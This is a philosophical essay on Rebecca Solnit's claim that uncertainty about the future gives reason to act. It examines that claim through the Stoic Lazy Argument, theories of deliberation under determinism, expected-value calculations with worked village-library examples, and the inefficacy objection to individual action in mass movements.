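# Hope as a reason to act when outcomes are unknown

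## What is the argument that uncertainty gives grounds for hope?

People who work for a cause that may well fail, such as stopping a war or slowing climate change, usually cannot tell whether their work will make any difference. The American writer and activist Rebecca Solnit argues that this uncertainty is a reason to act, because when nobody knows how things will turn out, what people do may still change them. Some people in this position conclude instead that their work is pointless. Solnit's best-known statement of the argument, in the 2015 foreword to *Hope in the Dark* (2004), is that "in the spaciousness of uncertainty is room to act". It raises old philosophical questions about when hope is rational, how much weight to give to consequences that nobody can foresee, and what one person's share in a large effort is worth.

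In the foreword, Solnit treats hope as a starting point for action, not a substitute for it. She does not use the word to mean a good mood or a belief that everything is or will be fine. In a 2023 interview with the Buddhist magazine Tricycle, she objected to the idea that people who feel bad cannot be hopeful.

### An essay from the spring of 2003

Solnit wrote the book in 2003 and early 2004, in response to the failure of protests to stop the Iraq War. By her count, between 10 and 30 million people marched against the war on a single weekend before the United States invaded in March 2003. Solnit had taken part in the protests, and in Atmos' 2026 interview *Rebecca Solnit*, she recalled how friends went from saying they had not stopped the war, which was true, to saying they had not done anything, which she thought was plainly false.

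In May 2003 Solnit sent an essay to TomDispatch, whose editor, Tom Engelhardt, did not take submissions. He told her he would probably never get to it, then read it at once and called to ask for it, as he later recounted in his introduction to *A Dream Three Times the Size of Texas*, an excerpt from the book. The essay went up on 19 May as "Acts of Hope". Readers emailed it around, other sites reposted it, and one activist printed it as a brochure. Nation Books published the expanded version in 2004, and a second edition followed in 2005. Haymarket Books reissued that text with the 2015 foreword, "Grounds for Hope". Solnit wrote this neater version of the argument twelve years after the first, having spent a long time on the road defending it, but she had already stated its core in 2003, when she wrote, "Despair presumes it knows what will happen next."

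### The argument in five steps

Solnit is an essayist and does not number her premises. Set out in order, they come to something like this:

1. Nobody knows what will happen.
2. So what people do, alone or with others, may affect what happens.
3. Optimists and pessimists both claim to know already, the first that all will be well without their help, the second that all is lost, and both therefore excuse themselves from acting.
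4. What people do matters even though they cannot know beforehand how, when or for whom it will matter, and may not know afterwards either.
5. The past gives evidence for all this, since it is full of changes that nobody expected and of people whose influence was greatest after their deaths.

The first premise is modest, which counts in its favour. In the 2003 essay, Solnit grants that there are "probabilities and likelihoods" and denies only that there are guarantees. Her favourite illustration is the American election of 2016. As she remembers it, forecasters gave Hillary Clinton an 87% chance of winning, and many people behaved as though it were 100%. She told Tricycle that outcomes with a 13% chance happen about 13% of the time. The example is odd for a writer on hope, because the unlikely result was the one she dreaded. Uncertainty supports fear as well as it supports hope. The Stanford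 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hope* (2017) includes Seneca's comparison of the two to a prisoner and the escort he is handcuffed to, marching together.

Solnit also moves between two versions of the premise. Sometimes she means that people do not know the future, and at other times that the future does not exist yet because people are making it now. Her argument needs the second version, because people can only shape a future that is not already settled. Ignorance of the future is not enough to establish this, since the future could be unknown but settled, like the contents of a sealed letter.

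The third premise contains the argument's criticism of people who despair. In a chapter on "easy despair", Solnit lists many motives for gloom, including plain exhaustion. She says that despair demands less of people than hope does, that bad news gives authority to whoever brings it, and that activists who are sure to lose can settle for being "beautiful losers", or at least virtuous ones. Her *Why climate despair is a luxury* (2023) extends the criticism to defeatism and cynicism, and argues that all these attitudes, like optimism, share "a false certainty that excuses inaction". Her evidence is her own acquaintance with the American left, and she may well be right about many of the people she met. But a convenient belief can also be true, so pointing out that despair is comfortable does not answer someone who has good grounds for thinking a cause lost.

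Solnit supports the fourth premise by comparing history to weather, where a difference too small to measure can produce a different storm. She contrasts it with checkers, where the game ends and somebody counts the pieces. She adds that many victories are invisible because they consist of things that did not happen, such as a species that did not die out. Recognizing such a victory requires knowing what would have happened if nobody had acted. This is a problem for people who think protest is useless because they see no results, but also for Solnit, since activists who do not know what would have happened can easily credit a movement with too much.

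The fifth premise links hope to memory. Solnit takes the link from the theologian Walter Brueggemann, who wrote that memory produces hope as amnesia produces despair. She thinks people who do not know how much has changed do not see that change is possible. Her examples run from the abolition of slavery to the fall of the Berlin Wall. They show that unlikely efforts sometimes succeed, but a list of successes cannot show how often.

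### Zinn's gamble

In her foreword, Solnit quotes at length from the historian Howard Zinn, who wrote *A People's History of the United States* and made a similar argument before her. Zinn published an early version of his essay "The Optimism of Uncertainty" in 1988. Most people now read the version in The Nation, which he adapted from a 2004 anthology. He begins by asking how he stays involved, and seemingly happy, when the powerful so often win. He answers that he is confident only that people should not give up the game before all the cards are on the table. Life is a gamble, he writes, and "Not to play is to foreclose any chance of winning."

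Most of Zinn's essay lists surprising events. The Russian revolution surprised even Lenin. Spain became a parliamentary democracy after Franco without a second civil war, which a veteran of the first had told Zinn would be necessary. The United States could not get its way in Vietnam, nor the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, despite their weapons. Zinn infers that apparent power is a poor guide to who will win, and that people who believe their cause is just need not be deterred by a "cold calculation of the balance of power". He adds that small acts can transform the world when millions of people multiply them, and that living decently now is a victory even if nothing comes of it. This last reason to act is of a different kind because it does not depend on the odds.

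Zinn's gambling metaphor shows that a poor chance is not the same as none. It doesn't show that the chance is worth taking, as Zinn wants, because people also cannot win a lottery without a ticket, and most lottery tickets are a bad buy. Solnit seems to have seen this problem. In one of her most-quoted lines, she says hope is not a lottery ticket but an ax for breaking down doors in an emergency. Someone with an ax can try to improve the odds, while a ticket-holder can only wait for the draw. But a single campaigner in a crowd of a million may feel closer to the ticket-holder. Zinn's sentence is least convincing in that case, because the campaign will go on, and may succeed, even if that one person stays at home.

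### Woolf and Bloch

The title of Rebecca Solnit's *Hope in the Dark* comes partly from Virginia Woolf. On 18 January 1915, less than six months after Britain entered the First World War, Woolf wrote in her diary that the future was dark, and that this was probably, all in all, "the best thing the future can be". Solnit takes "dark" to mean inscrutable rather than terrible, and complains that people often confuse the two. When the host of Wonder Cabinet's *Rebecca Solnit* (2026) said she had always taken the title to mean hope in terrible times, Solnit agreed that this was a misreading. Solnit has returned to Woolf's line repeatedly, including in a 2009 keynote at a Woolf conference that became an essay in her book *Men Explain Things to Me* (Blogging Woolf, 2014). Woolf offers no argument for her view, but Solnit takes from her the attitude that one might be glad not to know.

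A more substantial source for Solnit is the German Marxist philosopher Ernst Bloch. She takes from his *The Principle of Hope*, published in the 1950s, the distinction between fraudulent hope, which harms people, and genuine hope, which goes with an informed discontent. She counts the Bush administration's assurances that the war was going well as false hope, because the administration was telling people that nothing needed doing. But Bloch's own case for hope depends on more than ignorance of the future. He thought that the world really is unfinished, with tendencies that have not yet played out, and that hope is justified when it is based on a correct understanding of those tendencies. He called the right attitude towards them "militant optimism".

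Bloch and Zinn both use "optimism" for something close to what Solnit calls hope, while she uses it for one of the attitudes she opposes to hope. They disagree mostly about the word, but the difference makes her easy to misread.

### What the words mean

Philosophers usually start from the standard account, on which to hope for something is to desire it while believing it possible but not certain. Many think hope requires something more, but the standard account will do for now. It sets no minimum probability, so someone can hope for a cure that almost never works.

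Optimism and pessimism, in the usual sense, are high and low estimates of the chance of a good outcome, and both leave room for doubt. Fatalism is the belief that the outcome will be the same whatever one does. Despair is giving up on an outcome one still wants. Solnit used to treat despair as a claim to knowledge, but by 2023 she distinguished the emotion, which she respects and sometimes feels, from despair as an "analysis" of the facts.

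A person's credence in something is how likely she takes it to be, on a scale from 0 (certainly not) to 1 (certainly). Suppose a council may close a village library, and the residents are deciding whether to campaign against the closure. Each person below has one credence that the library will survive if the residents campaign and another that it will survive if they do not. The figures are invented.

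| | If they campaign | If they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Solnit's optimist | 1 | 1 |
| Solnit's pessimist | 0 | 0 |
| Optimist in the usual sense | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Pessimist in the usual sense | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Fatalist who does not know the outcome | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Solnit's optimist and pessimist are in the first two rows. Both are fatalists, and both are much narrower types than the words suggest. For example, most people who call themselves pessimists about the climate belong in the fourth row.

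Expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability, shows why that matters. Suppose the residents would give 1,000 hours of their time to keep the library, losing it counts as zero, and a campaign would take 20 hours. The ordinary pessimist thinks the library has a 0.05 chance of surviving without a campaign and a 0.10 chance with one. Doing nothing is then worth 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 hours, and campaigning is worth 0.10 × 1,000 − 20 = 80 hours. She should campaign, even though she thinks there is a 90% chance that they will lose. If she thought a campaign would raise the chance only from 0.05 to 0.06, campaigning would be worth 40 hours, and she should stay at home. Success is possible in both cases, so her decision depends on how much the campaign would raise its probability.

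Solnit's optimist expects 1,000 hours from doing nothing and 980 from campaigning. Her pessimist expects zero and minus 20. Given their beliefs, both are right to stay at home, so the third premise holds for the people she describes. Their mistake is in what they believe. But certainty about the result does not by itself justify staying at home. A resident who is sure that the library will survive *because* people will fight for it still has good reason to join the fight. Solnit's wording allows for this, since her optimists think that all will be fine "without our involvement".

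### What the later books add

Solnit has published two more books on this theme. *No Straight Road Takes You There* (2025) collects twenty previously published essays. In its introduction, she says she aims to map the "circuitous routes that change takes" (quoted in Shelf Awareness, 2025). *The Beginning Comes After the End* came out in March 2026. Publishers Weekly called it "ardent yet repetitive", and it does rest on the same premises as her earlier work.

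Solnit now puts more emphasis on the past, however. She says that hope looks backward, because only someone who remembers how things used to be, such as how women lived before feminism, can see that anything has changed. She also has a new explanation of what her optimists and pessimists have in common. In *Books*, an interview for the magazine Kinfolk, she told Rhian Sasseen (2026) that both live in a "boundless present", because the optimists think the world is stable and the pessimists think that everything bad in it is permanent. She had made a related point about forecasting in *The Most Important Thing We Can Do to Fight Climate Change Is Try* (2015), using the example of the "population bomb", a fear based on the assumption that women would keep having children at the rate of the 1960s.

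Solnit's newsletter essay *Climate* (September 2026) applies the point to a Canadian government report that projects about 5°C of warming in Canada by the end of the century. She complains that the report treats this warming as inevitable when it is something to prevent. The passage she quotes ties the figure to a scenario that roughly matches current global policies, so it is a forecast of what will happen if policy stays much as it is. One can therefore accept the projection completely without being a fatalist, and see it as a reason to change those policies.

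On Solnit's website, hope still means only that "we will keep showing up", with no promise of winning. Yet she told Atmos that in the big picture "we're winning", and she presents the rise of the right as a backlash against changes that have mostly succeeded. This is optimism in the ordinary sense. It may be correct, but it needs evidence about which way things are going, and uncertainty about the future doesn't provide any.

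Solnit's argument leaves several issues unsettled. Uncertainty alone does not give people room to act, since nobody watching a coin toss can change how the coin lands. A crowd may have influence that no single member seems to have. Acts with unforeseeable results may do harm as easily as good. Whether hopeful people do more than gloomy ones has to be tested by experiment.

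## When does not knowing the outcome leave room for influence?

Solnit's optimist and pessimist both start from a belief about how things will turn out and conclude that they need not do anything. Philosophers were already arguing over that inference in antiquity. The Roman statesman Cicero, in *de Fato*, a treatise on fate from 44 BC, reports a version that they called the Lazy Argument. It concerns someone who is ill:

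1. If fate has it that you will recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If fate has it that you will not recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. Fate has it one way or the other.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

The argument got its name because anyone who accepted it would have no reason to do anything. Cicero adds that it works just as well without the word "fate", if we assume instead that the statement "you will recover" has always been either true or false.

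### Chrysippus and the doctor

The best-known reply comes from Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in Athens in the third century BC. The Stoics believed that fate governs everything, so he could not reject the third step. Instead, he objected to the words "whether or not". He thought some events are fixed on their own, such as the day of Socrates' death, while others come with conditions. If Laius is fated to father Oedipus, it is absurd to add that he will do so whether or not he sleeps with a woman. If Milo is going to wrestle at Olympia, he will need an opponent. Likewise, the patient may be fated to recover by calling the doctor, in which case the call is fated too.

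The examples don't quite fit the case, since wrestling requires an opponent but many people recover without a doctor. Hildebrandt (2022), in *Alexander of Aphrodisias' Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism*, concludes that Chrysippus must have meant something more general. On her reading, fate is the whole web of causes, including what people think and do, and the Lazy Argument rests on mistaking it for a series of milestones in a person's life. In her example, a child has fallen into a pond. If you decide to save the child and it lives, fate included both your decision and the child's survival, but it does not follow that the child would have lived if you had decided otherwise.

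The mistake is therefore in the first two steps. "You will recover" does not imply "You will recover whether or not you call a doctor", because the second statement also says what would happen if you acted differently. Chrysippus's reply does not show that doctors are any use. If a doctor is bad enough, the patient should not call them, but because of the doctor's incompetence rather than fate.

Solnit's optimist in effect accepts the first step and goes straight to the conclusion, and her pessimist does the same with the second. The eco-philosopher Kathleen Dean Moore describes a similar pair, as I Want Better Catastrophe's *Hope in the, like, really dark* recounts. "Blind despair" is the belief that nothing one does will make a difference, and "blind hope" is the belief that things will somehow work out. She thinks both leave people with no reason to do anything.

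Unlike these people, someone who accepts the Lazy Argument does not have to claim to know the outcome. They can be completely unsure whether the patient will recover and still refuse to call the doctor. This is a difficulty for Solnit, because convincing people that they do not know the future will not move them to act if they also believe that nothing they do will affect it.

Cicero says that Carneades, a later head of Plato's Academy, disliked Chrysippus's way of answering and objected to the Stoics instead that if earlier causes produce everything, then necessity produces everything, and nothing is in our power. Hildebrandt thinks a worry of this kind survives Chrysippus's reply. Even if my acts make a difference, I may not be to blame for my laziness if I could not have avoided it. But that is a question about responsibility, and the patient deciding whether to call the doctor can leave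 it open.

Around AD 200 the Aristotelian philosopher Alexander of Aphrodisias made a shrewder attack, which Hildebrandt thinks Chrysippus's reply does not answer. Alexander argued that nobody can be sure whether the Stoics are right, and that it is safer not to believe them. If they are wrong and people believe them, some people will grow lazy and leave good things undone. If they are right and people doubt them, nothing is lost, because everyone will do what they were always going to do. This argument concerns which belief is prudent, not which is true. It also depends on whether fatalism makes people lazy, which psychologists have since tested in experiments.

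### Deliberating about a settled future

Chrysippus's reply suggests that Solnit's argument can hold even if the future is settled, so long as what people do is among the things that settle it. The argument seemed to need an unsettled future because the recipient of a sealed letter cannot change its contents by not knowing them. Someone deciding whether to call a doctor is in a different position, because her decision helps determine what happens.

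Philosophers still disagree about whether a person who believes in determinism can deliberate without contradicting herself. Determinism is the view that earlier events and the laws of nature make every event inevitable, including every human act. In *On the Compatibility of Rational Deliberation and Determinism*, Caruso (2020) cites his own experience as evidence that she can. He weighed up what to wear one morning while believing that causes beyond his control would determine the result. He argues that rational deliberation places two requirements on a person's beliefs. She must not be certain which option she will take, and she must believe that, in normal conditions, if she judged an option best, she would take it as a result. A determinist can meet both, because she doesn't know enough about the causes to predict her own choice.

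Caruso needs the second requirement because of a case from the philosopher Peter van Inwagen. You are in a room with two doors and know that one is locked, but not which. You don't know which door you will leave by, but there seems to be no point in deliberating about it, since your preference won't open a locked door. You can still deliberate about which handle to try. So not knowing the outcome isn't enough for deliberation to make sense, and you also have to believe that your choice has an effect.

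Kapitan (1986), in *Deliberation and the Presumption of Open Alternatives*, reaches much the same two conditions using the example of a hiker at a fork. The hiker says he can take either path because he would go left if he chose to and right if he chose to, and because he knows of nothing that will make him choose one of them. Cohen (2018), in *Deliberating in the presence of manipulation*, objects to such accounts with the example of a deliberator who believes that a manipulator's scheme will determine whatever she does. Caruso answers that she too can deliberate rationally. This dispute probably doesn't matter to someone deciding whether to join a campaign.

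Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, goes further and doubts that deliberating requires not knowing what you will choose. Suppose your best friend is confident that you will adopt a certain child, and you believe her. You have still not decided, because you do not yet see the reasons as she expects you to see them. Trusting her prediction need not stop you from coming to see them that way. If Hieronymi is right, Caruso's first requirement is too strict, and someone can sensibly make a decision even if she already regards its result as certain.

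### How much influence is enough

Having some influence doesn't mean that it is worth using. Let a be the probability of the outcome if one acts and b its probability if one does not, so that influence is a − b. The decision rule that follows from expected value is to act if

(a − b) × value of the outcome > cost of acting.

Take the village library again, and a resident who would give 1,000 hours of her time to keep it. She thinks that a petition, which would cost her 5 hours, would raise its chance of survival from 0.02 to 0.03. Her influence is 0.01, which is worth 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 hours, so she should organise the petition. She will also probably lose, with a probability of 0.97. If the petition would raise the chance only to 0.024, it would be worth 4 hours and she should not bother. (How one person among many can have even this much influence is a separate problem.)

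The same reasoning gives the value of any bet. In the textbook chapter *Decision Theory*, a ticket that pays $1 if some statement is true has an expected value, in dollars, equal to one's credence in the statement. The resident is in effect adding one percentage point to the chance of an outcome worth 1,000 hours, so she should be willing to spend up to 10 hours on it.

The rule depends on accurate numbers, and two of them are easy to get wrong. The cost has to include what she would otherwise have done with the time, such as working for a cause where she has more influence. The value of a has to allow for the possibility that she will start and then give up. Philosophers discuss this problem using the example of Professor Procrastinate, who has good reason to write a review but knows that he will put it off. Hieronymi thinks he should decline the invitation unless he can find a way to make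 himself do the work, such as a side bet that raises the stakes. If he can, his procrastination was not a fixed fact, and he should accept. Similarly, a resident who tends to drop petitions halfway should either find a partner or use a lower value of a than a more reliable person would.

### The limit that near-certainty sets

Estimating a and b is hard. People more often have a view about how likely the outcome is overall, and this turns out to limit how much influence they can have. Let q be the probability that one acts, and p the overall probability of the outcome. Then

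p = qa + (1 − q)b.

Probabilities are never negative, so qa is at most p, and a is at most p/q. Influence is a − b, which is at most a, so it is also at most p/q.

The same argument works for failure, whose overall probability, 1 − p, is the sum of q(1 − a), for the case in which one acts, and (1 − q)(1 − b), for the case in which one does not. So 1 − b is at most (1 − p)/(1 − q). Since a is at most 1, a − b is at most 1 − b, and (1 − p)/(1 − q) is a second ceiling on influence. Influence cannot exceed the lower of the two ceilings.

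The table below gives the ceilings when she is equally likely to act or not (q = 0.5). The last column uses the library's value of 1,000 hours.

| Overall probability of the outcome (p) | Most influence possible | Most that acting could be worth, in hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0.04 | 40 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 200 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 200 |
| 0.98 | 0.04 | 40 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

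The top and bottom rows show Solnit's pessimist and optimist. Her claim about them holds exactly, because someone who is certain of the outcome, and unsure whether she will act, must think she has no influence. In this sense the argument needs uncertainty. Pessimism and optimism also lower the ceiling equally, so it is 0.04 whether a person gives the library a 2% chance or a 98% chance.

But that ceiling is well above what the petition needs. With a cost of 5 hours and a value of 1,000, an influence of 0.005 is enough, and the ceiling falls below this only when p is under 0.0025 or over 0.9975. So when people care a great deal about an outcome, being fairly sure of it is a poor reason not to look into their influence. The table does not imply, though, that anyone's influence comes near the ceiling.

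The value of q matters as well. Suppose the resident thinks the library has a 2% chance of staying open and that there is a 2% chance she will organise the petition. Then p/q = 1, and she could consistently believe that the petition is certain to work if she organises it and that the library is nearly certain to close. In that case she is pessimistic about the library because she doubts that she will act, which gives her no reason to stay at home. Similarly, an optimist may be confident because she is nearly sure that she will do her part.

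### What the limit assumes

First, q must be neither 0 nor 1. If she is certain that she will act, then p equals a, and p gives her no information about b. Hieronymi's cases of predictable decisions are like this. Someone can be sure that she will take a job and that she would not have it if she turned it down, so the outcome is certain and depends entirely on her.

Secondly, a and b must measure what the act would cause, not what it would be a sign of. Libraries whose users organise petitions may survive more often because their users are already numerous and loud. In that case, a petition is evidence that the library will survive but doesn't help it survive. Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* describes the dispute between evidential decision theory, which ranks options by what they are evidence for, and causal decision theory, which ranks them by what the agent believes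 they would cause. Kment thinks there are counterexamples to both and proposes a third account. The rule used here is the causal one.

On the causal reading, the equation for p holds only if acting is not a sign of something else that affects the outcome. In an imaginary village, half of all illnesses are incurable and the local doctor can cure the other half. By bad luck or bad judgement, people send for him only when the illness is incurable. Everyone who falls ill dies, so p = 0, and by the formula nobody has any influence. Yet calling the doctor to a patient whose illness nobody had identified would give that patient a 50% chance. A pessimist who points to a long record of failure may likewise be underestimating people's influence, if they have only tried when things were already hopeless.

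A third assumption is that a person can have a probability for her own choice. The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi deny that she can while she is deliberating. Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*, examines their argument from betting. If a probability is the rate at which someone would bet, a bet on her own choice is useless for measuring it. If the resident is offered a large enough prize for organising the petition, she will take the bet at almost any odds and then organise it, so her willingness to bet reflects the prize rather than how likely she was to act.

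Rabinowicz distinguished two theses about a person choosing among options. The weak thesis is that she does not give any option a probability of 0 or 1, and the strong thesis is that she gives them no probabilities at all. Levi's reply, *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, defends the general idea but rejects even the weak thesis in that form.

Alan Hájek takes the opposite side in *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016). One of his objections, which Liu and Price discuss in *Heart of DARCness* (2019), bears directly on p. He imagines choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, knowing that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can't assign a probability to going to Iraq, he can't assign one to his wife's worrying either. Likewise, on Levi's view, a resident who is still deciding has no overall probability for the library's survival, unless she is a fatalist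 who thinks the chance is the same whatever she does, in which case q drops out of the equation.

Liu and Price think much of the disagreement is about words. Their example is Agatha Christie's Miss Marple, who was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it, found new evidence at lunch, and is now pacing the garden. We can say either that she has no credence until she comes in for tea, or that she still has her old credence, but flagged. They defend a version of Levi's thesis on a narrow understanding of "credence", and grant that it fails on a broad one.

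The dispute matters little in practice. The decision rule uses only a, b, the value and the cost, and nobody in the debate objects to those. Only the limit uses q, and those who deny that a deliberator can have a value for q accept that she can have one before she starts deliberating, and that anyone watching her can have one too.

### The coin toss

Uncertainty leaves room for influence but does not create it. Suppose you have bet on heads and somebody tosses a fair coin. The probability of heads is 0.5, which is as uncertain as it can be, and the limit on influence in the table is at its highest, 1. Yet your influence is zero, because the probability stays at 0.5 whether you shout at the coin or keep quiet.

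Hieronymi gives a graver case, a genetic condition with a 30% chance of developing into a terminal illness, where none of the patient's decisions can affect that chance. She thinks the attitude she calls fatalistic is right here. The patient should accept that the outcome does not depend on her and plan around it. She can still do plenty, such as putting her affairs in order, but it would not be sensible to try to prevent the illness. This limited fatalism is a correct belief about one outcome. Solnit's optimist and pessimist mistakenly extend it to outcomes that people can affect.

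In the foreword to *Hope in the Dark*, Solnit says only that recognising uncertainty means recognising that "you may be able to influence the outcomes". The decision rule requires an estimate of how much, which "may" doesn't provide. Much of her evidence concerns failed forecasts. In her 2015 essay in The Nation, for example, she says that Barack Obama's victory in 2008 was as hard to foresee in 2003 as same-sex marriage was in 1977. Such failures are a good reason to move one's estimate of p away from 0 or 1. That raises the ceiling on influence but not the influence itself, because surprises can come from causes that no campaigner affected.

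The argument also needs some reason to think that a is greater than b. One kind of reason is a way for the act to bring about the outcome. In Solnit's example of Black Mesa, where a company mined coal on Hopi and Navajo land until 2005, opponents brought lawsuits, and courts can stop a mine. Another kind is a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, such as how long the mine would have kept operating without the lawsuits. Solnit's short account does not include this comparison, and without it we cannot tell how much influence the activists had.

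The evidence does not have to be conclusive. Suppose the resident thinks there is one chance in ten that her petition would raise the library's chances by 0.1, and nine in ten that the council will throw it away unread. Her expected influence is then 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, the same figure that justified the 5 hours before. So even a possibility of influence can give her a reason to act, which is the best argument for Solnit's inference. This argument depends on the petition being more likely to help than to harm. The problem of unforeseeable effects is that if an act might push the outcome either way and nobody can tell which, the possible gains and losses may cancel.

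### When total success is out of reach

Sometimes people can be certain of failing at what they most want. Solnit responds with the example of Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005. Hundreds of people took fishing boats, rowboats and other small craft to rescue strangers from roofs and attics. Some had driven from Texas and had to evade the authorities to get in. Solnit says none of them reasoned that the effort was futile because they could not rescue everyone.

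A boat owner had no influence on the outcome "everybody is saved", because its probability was zero whatever he did, but other outcomes also had value. The rule extends to goals that can be partly achieved if we multiply the value of each possible result by the difference that acting makes to its probability, add these up, and compare the total with what we give up by acting. If a boat owner brought out 20 people, and other boats would have reached 15 of them in time, his trip saved five lives, which was still an excellent reason to go.

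The patient in the Lazy Argument is in the same position. She is certain to die at some time, but as Hieronymi notes, people can reasonably try to affect when. Global warming is similar. *I Want a Better Catastrophe* quotes Solnit, who writes that the planet will heat up and species will die out, "but how many, how hot, and what survives depends on ...". Someone who is certain that the world will miss a temperature target has an argument against hoping to meet it, but not against trying to limit the overshoot.

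This part of Solnit's case is strong, but Katrina is a favorable example. A man in a boat who can see a family on a roof can see that he can help. People who call other causes futile often mean that they can't see how their efforts would help, so the example assumes what they doubt. Some goals also have no useful halfway point. If a council comes within one vote of keeping a library open, the library still closes. And knowing that some good is always possible doesn't settle which good to pursue. The writer Richard Heinberg, whom the same chapter quotes, takes heart from knowing that there is "always something I can do to make things better". He may be right, but that something may be very little, and the time might be better spent elsewhere. Solnit allows for this when she adds that working for the kind of change that might have prevented the flood matters too.

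### Trying as a way to find out

People who cannot tell whether they have any influence can sometimes find out with little effort. Suppose a villager wants the council to reopen a footpath and would give up to 50 hours of her time for that result. A full campaign would take 10 hours. She thinks there is a 10% chance that the council is open to persuasion, in which case the campaign will succeed, and a 90% chance that nothing will work. She could find out which is true by spending one hour talking to the councillor in charge.

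If she commits to the campaign without finding out whether it will work, her expected result is 0.1 × 50 − 10 = −5 hours, which is worse than the 0 she gets by doing nothing. If she has the conversation first, she spends 1 hour for certain and campaigns only in the 10% of cases where it will work, gaining 50 − 10 = 40 hours. Her expected result is then 0.1 × 40 − 1 = +3 hours. The campaign is no more likely to work than before, but the conversation is worth having because it lets her stop before spending 10 hours on a campaign that would fail.

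It also lowers the confidence that she needs in order to start. To campaign without having the conversation first, she would have to think the chance of a persuadable council was above 20%, but to have the conversation she needs only more than 2.5%. Similarly, someone in van Inwagen's room with two doors can't usefully decide which door to leave by, but he can try a handle. In *Hope in the Dark*, Solnit describes hope as a sense that there might be a door somewhere, and she complains about radicals who spend their time denouncing the wall.

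A trial can mislead. Suppose the councillor politely encourages one in five people whose campaigns will fail. The villager then wastes 10 hours in 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of cases, and the value of asking first drops from 3 hours to 1.2. If he encourages one in three, the value drops to zero. A small trial can also fail where a large effort would succeed, as when a council ignores ten signatures but gives way to a thousand.

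If a person gives the campaign no chance, the conversation is worth −1 to her, so she will not have it and will never get the evidence that could change her mind. Solnit's pessimist misses the evidence in this way, and so does her optimist, who sees no need to ask. A villager who gives the campaign a 3% chance will ask, and if the answer is no, she will have lost an hour and can reasonably give up.

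But all this works only where results arrive soon and in a form people can understand. To the extent that Solnit is right that people may never learn how their acts mattered, a trial of a campaign whose effects take decades will show nothing, and that isn't evidence that the campaign has failed.

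## Can one person's act matter when the outcome depends on millions?

Most of the changes that interest Solnit took far more people than one villager and a councillor. She writes of "you alone or you in concert with" several million others, and Zinn relies on millions of people to multiply small acts. Both describe what the millions achieve together, but someone deciding whether to join them also needs to know what she would add.

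Suppose a government will withdraw a law if at least 700,000 people march against it. A million people march, and the government withdraws the law. It would have done the same if 999,999 had marched, so the result did not depend on any one marcher. If only 400,000 march, the law stays, and again the result did not depend on any one marcher. In both cases each marcher's influence seems to be zero, however uncertain everyone was about the result.

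Philosophers call this the inefficacy objection. Those who raise it, unlike those who make the Lazy Argument, accept that the outcome depends on what people do. Philosophers have discussed it mainly as a problem for consequentialism, the view that an act is right or wrong because of its consequences. If no single factory's smoke harms anyone, consequentialists seem unable to condemn any of the thousands of owners whose smoke together makes people ill. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, defends consequentialism against the objection but admits that the theory appears to fail here "even by its own lights".

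### One act in a thousand

The marchers have left out the case in which exactly 700,000 people march and the law goes, but would have stayed if any one of them had stayed at home. Kagan works out what such a possibility is worth with the example of a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. Whether a customer makes a difference depends on the day's total, not on being the 25th to buy. If the butcher sells 67 chickens, he orders two crates, as he would have if he had sold 66, so no customer made a difference. If he sells exactly 50, any one of the 50 customers could have prevented the second order by not buying.

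If a butcher orders chickens in crates of 25, a customer who has no idea how many will be sold has a 1 in 25 chance that her purchase will bring the total to a multiple of 25. In that case, not buying spares 25 chickens. Her expected effect is 1/25 × 25 = 1 chicken, the same as if the butcher ordered them singly. The crate size cancels out, so she does not need to know it. Likewise, if every thousandth act triggers a change of size 1,000, each act has an expected effect of 1.

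This depends on her not knowing the total. Kagan imagines a reliable source telling her that exactly 66 other people will buy a chicken that day, and he concedes that her purchase would then do no harm to chickens. Likewise, a marcher who knew that exactly a million others were coming would have no expected influence. Unlike in the coin toss, not knowing how many others will act gives each person some expected influence, because enough people acting together can bring about the change.

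Kagan also sets aside the effect of a person's example on other people, though he thinks it is often significant. Influencing others may be most of what campaigners do. If adding one marcher is worth something, persuading ten people to march is worth about ten times as much.

### Richard's T-shirts

The figure of 1 in 25 is the weak point. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences response*, describes Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. Crossing that threshold would add 5,000 shirts, so by Kagan's reasoning each purchase should add about one. But for one purchase to matter, Richard would have to sell exactly 18,001 shirts, and his sales record makes that extremely unlikely. If the chance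 were one in five million, the expected effect of buying a shirt would be a thousandth of a shirt.

Budolfson thinks real supply chains are more like Richard's business than Kagan's butcher. Shops and wholesalers always have some spare stock, which absorbs small changes in demand. Many American ranchers raise as many cattle as their land and budget allow, and a tiny change in price would hardly affect the number. So people often know enough to be nearly sure that they are not close to a threshold.

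He is right that the average effect of an act need not be its expected effect. But his example does not quite fit the original puzzle, in which the group's action matters and the individual's doesn't. *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) argues that if a buffer is so large that one person's boycott is pointless, a boycott by everyone who might realistically join could be pointless too. Richard would still print 20,000 shirts if a thousand customers left.

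In a 1971 passage that Budolfson quotes, Allan Gibbard points out that the combined effect of many people's acts is the sum of what each act adds to the effect of those before it. Suppose 3,001 new customers raise Richard's shirt sales from 15,000 to 18,001. They cause 5,000 more shirts to be made, an average of about 1.7 per customer. A buyer can expect to add almost no shirts only if he is almost sure that the other 3,000 will not come.

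This matters for Solnit's argument because people who are sure that a movement will stay small have reason to think joining it is useless, and they lose that reason if they think it might grow a great deal, even if they can't say how far. Her examples of changes that nobody predicted are better evidence here than they were for influence in general, because many are movements that outgrew the forecasts.

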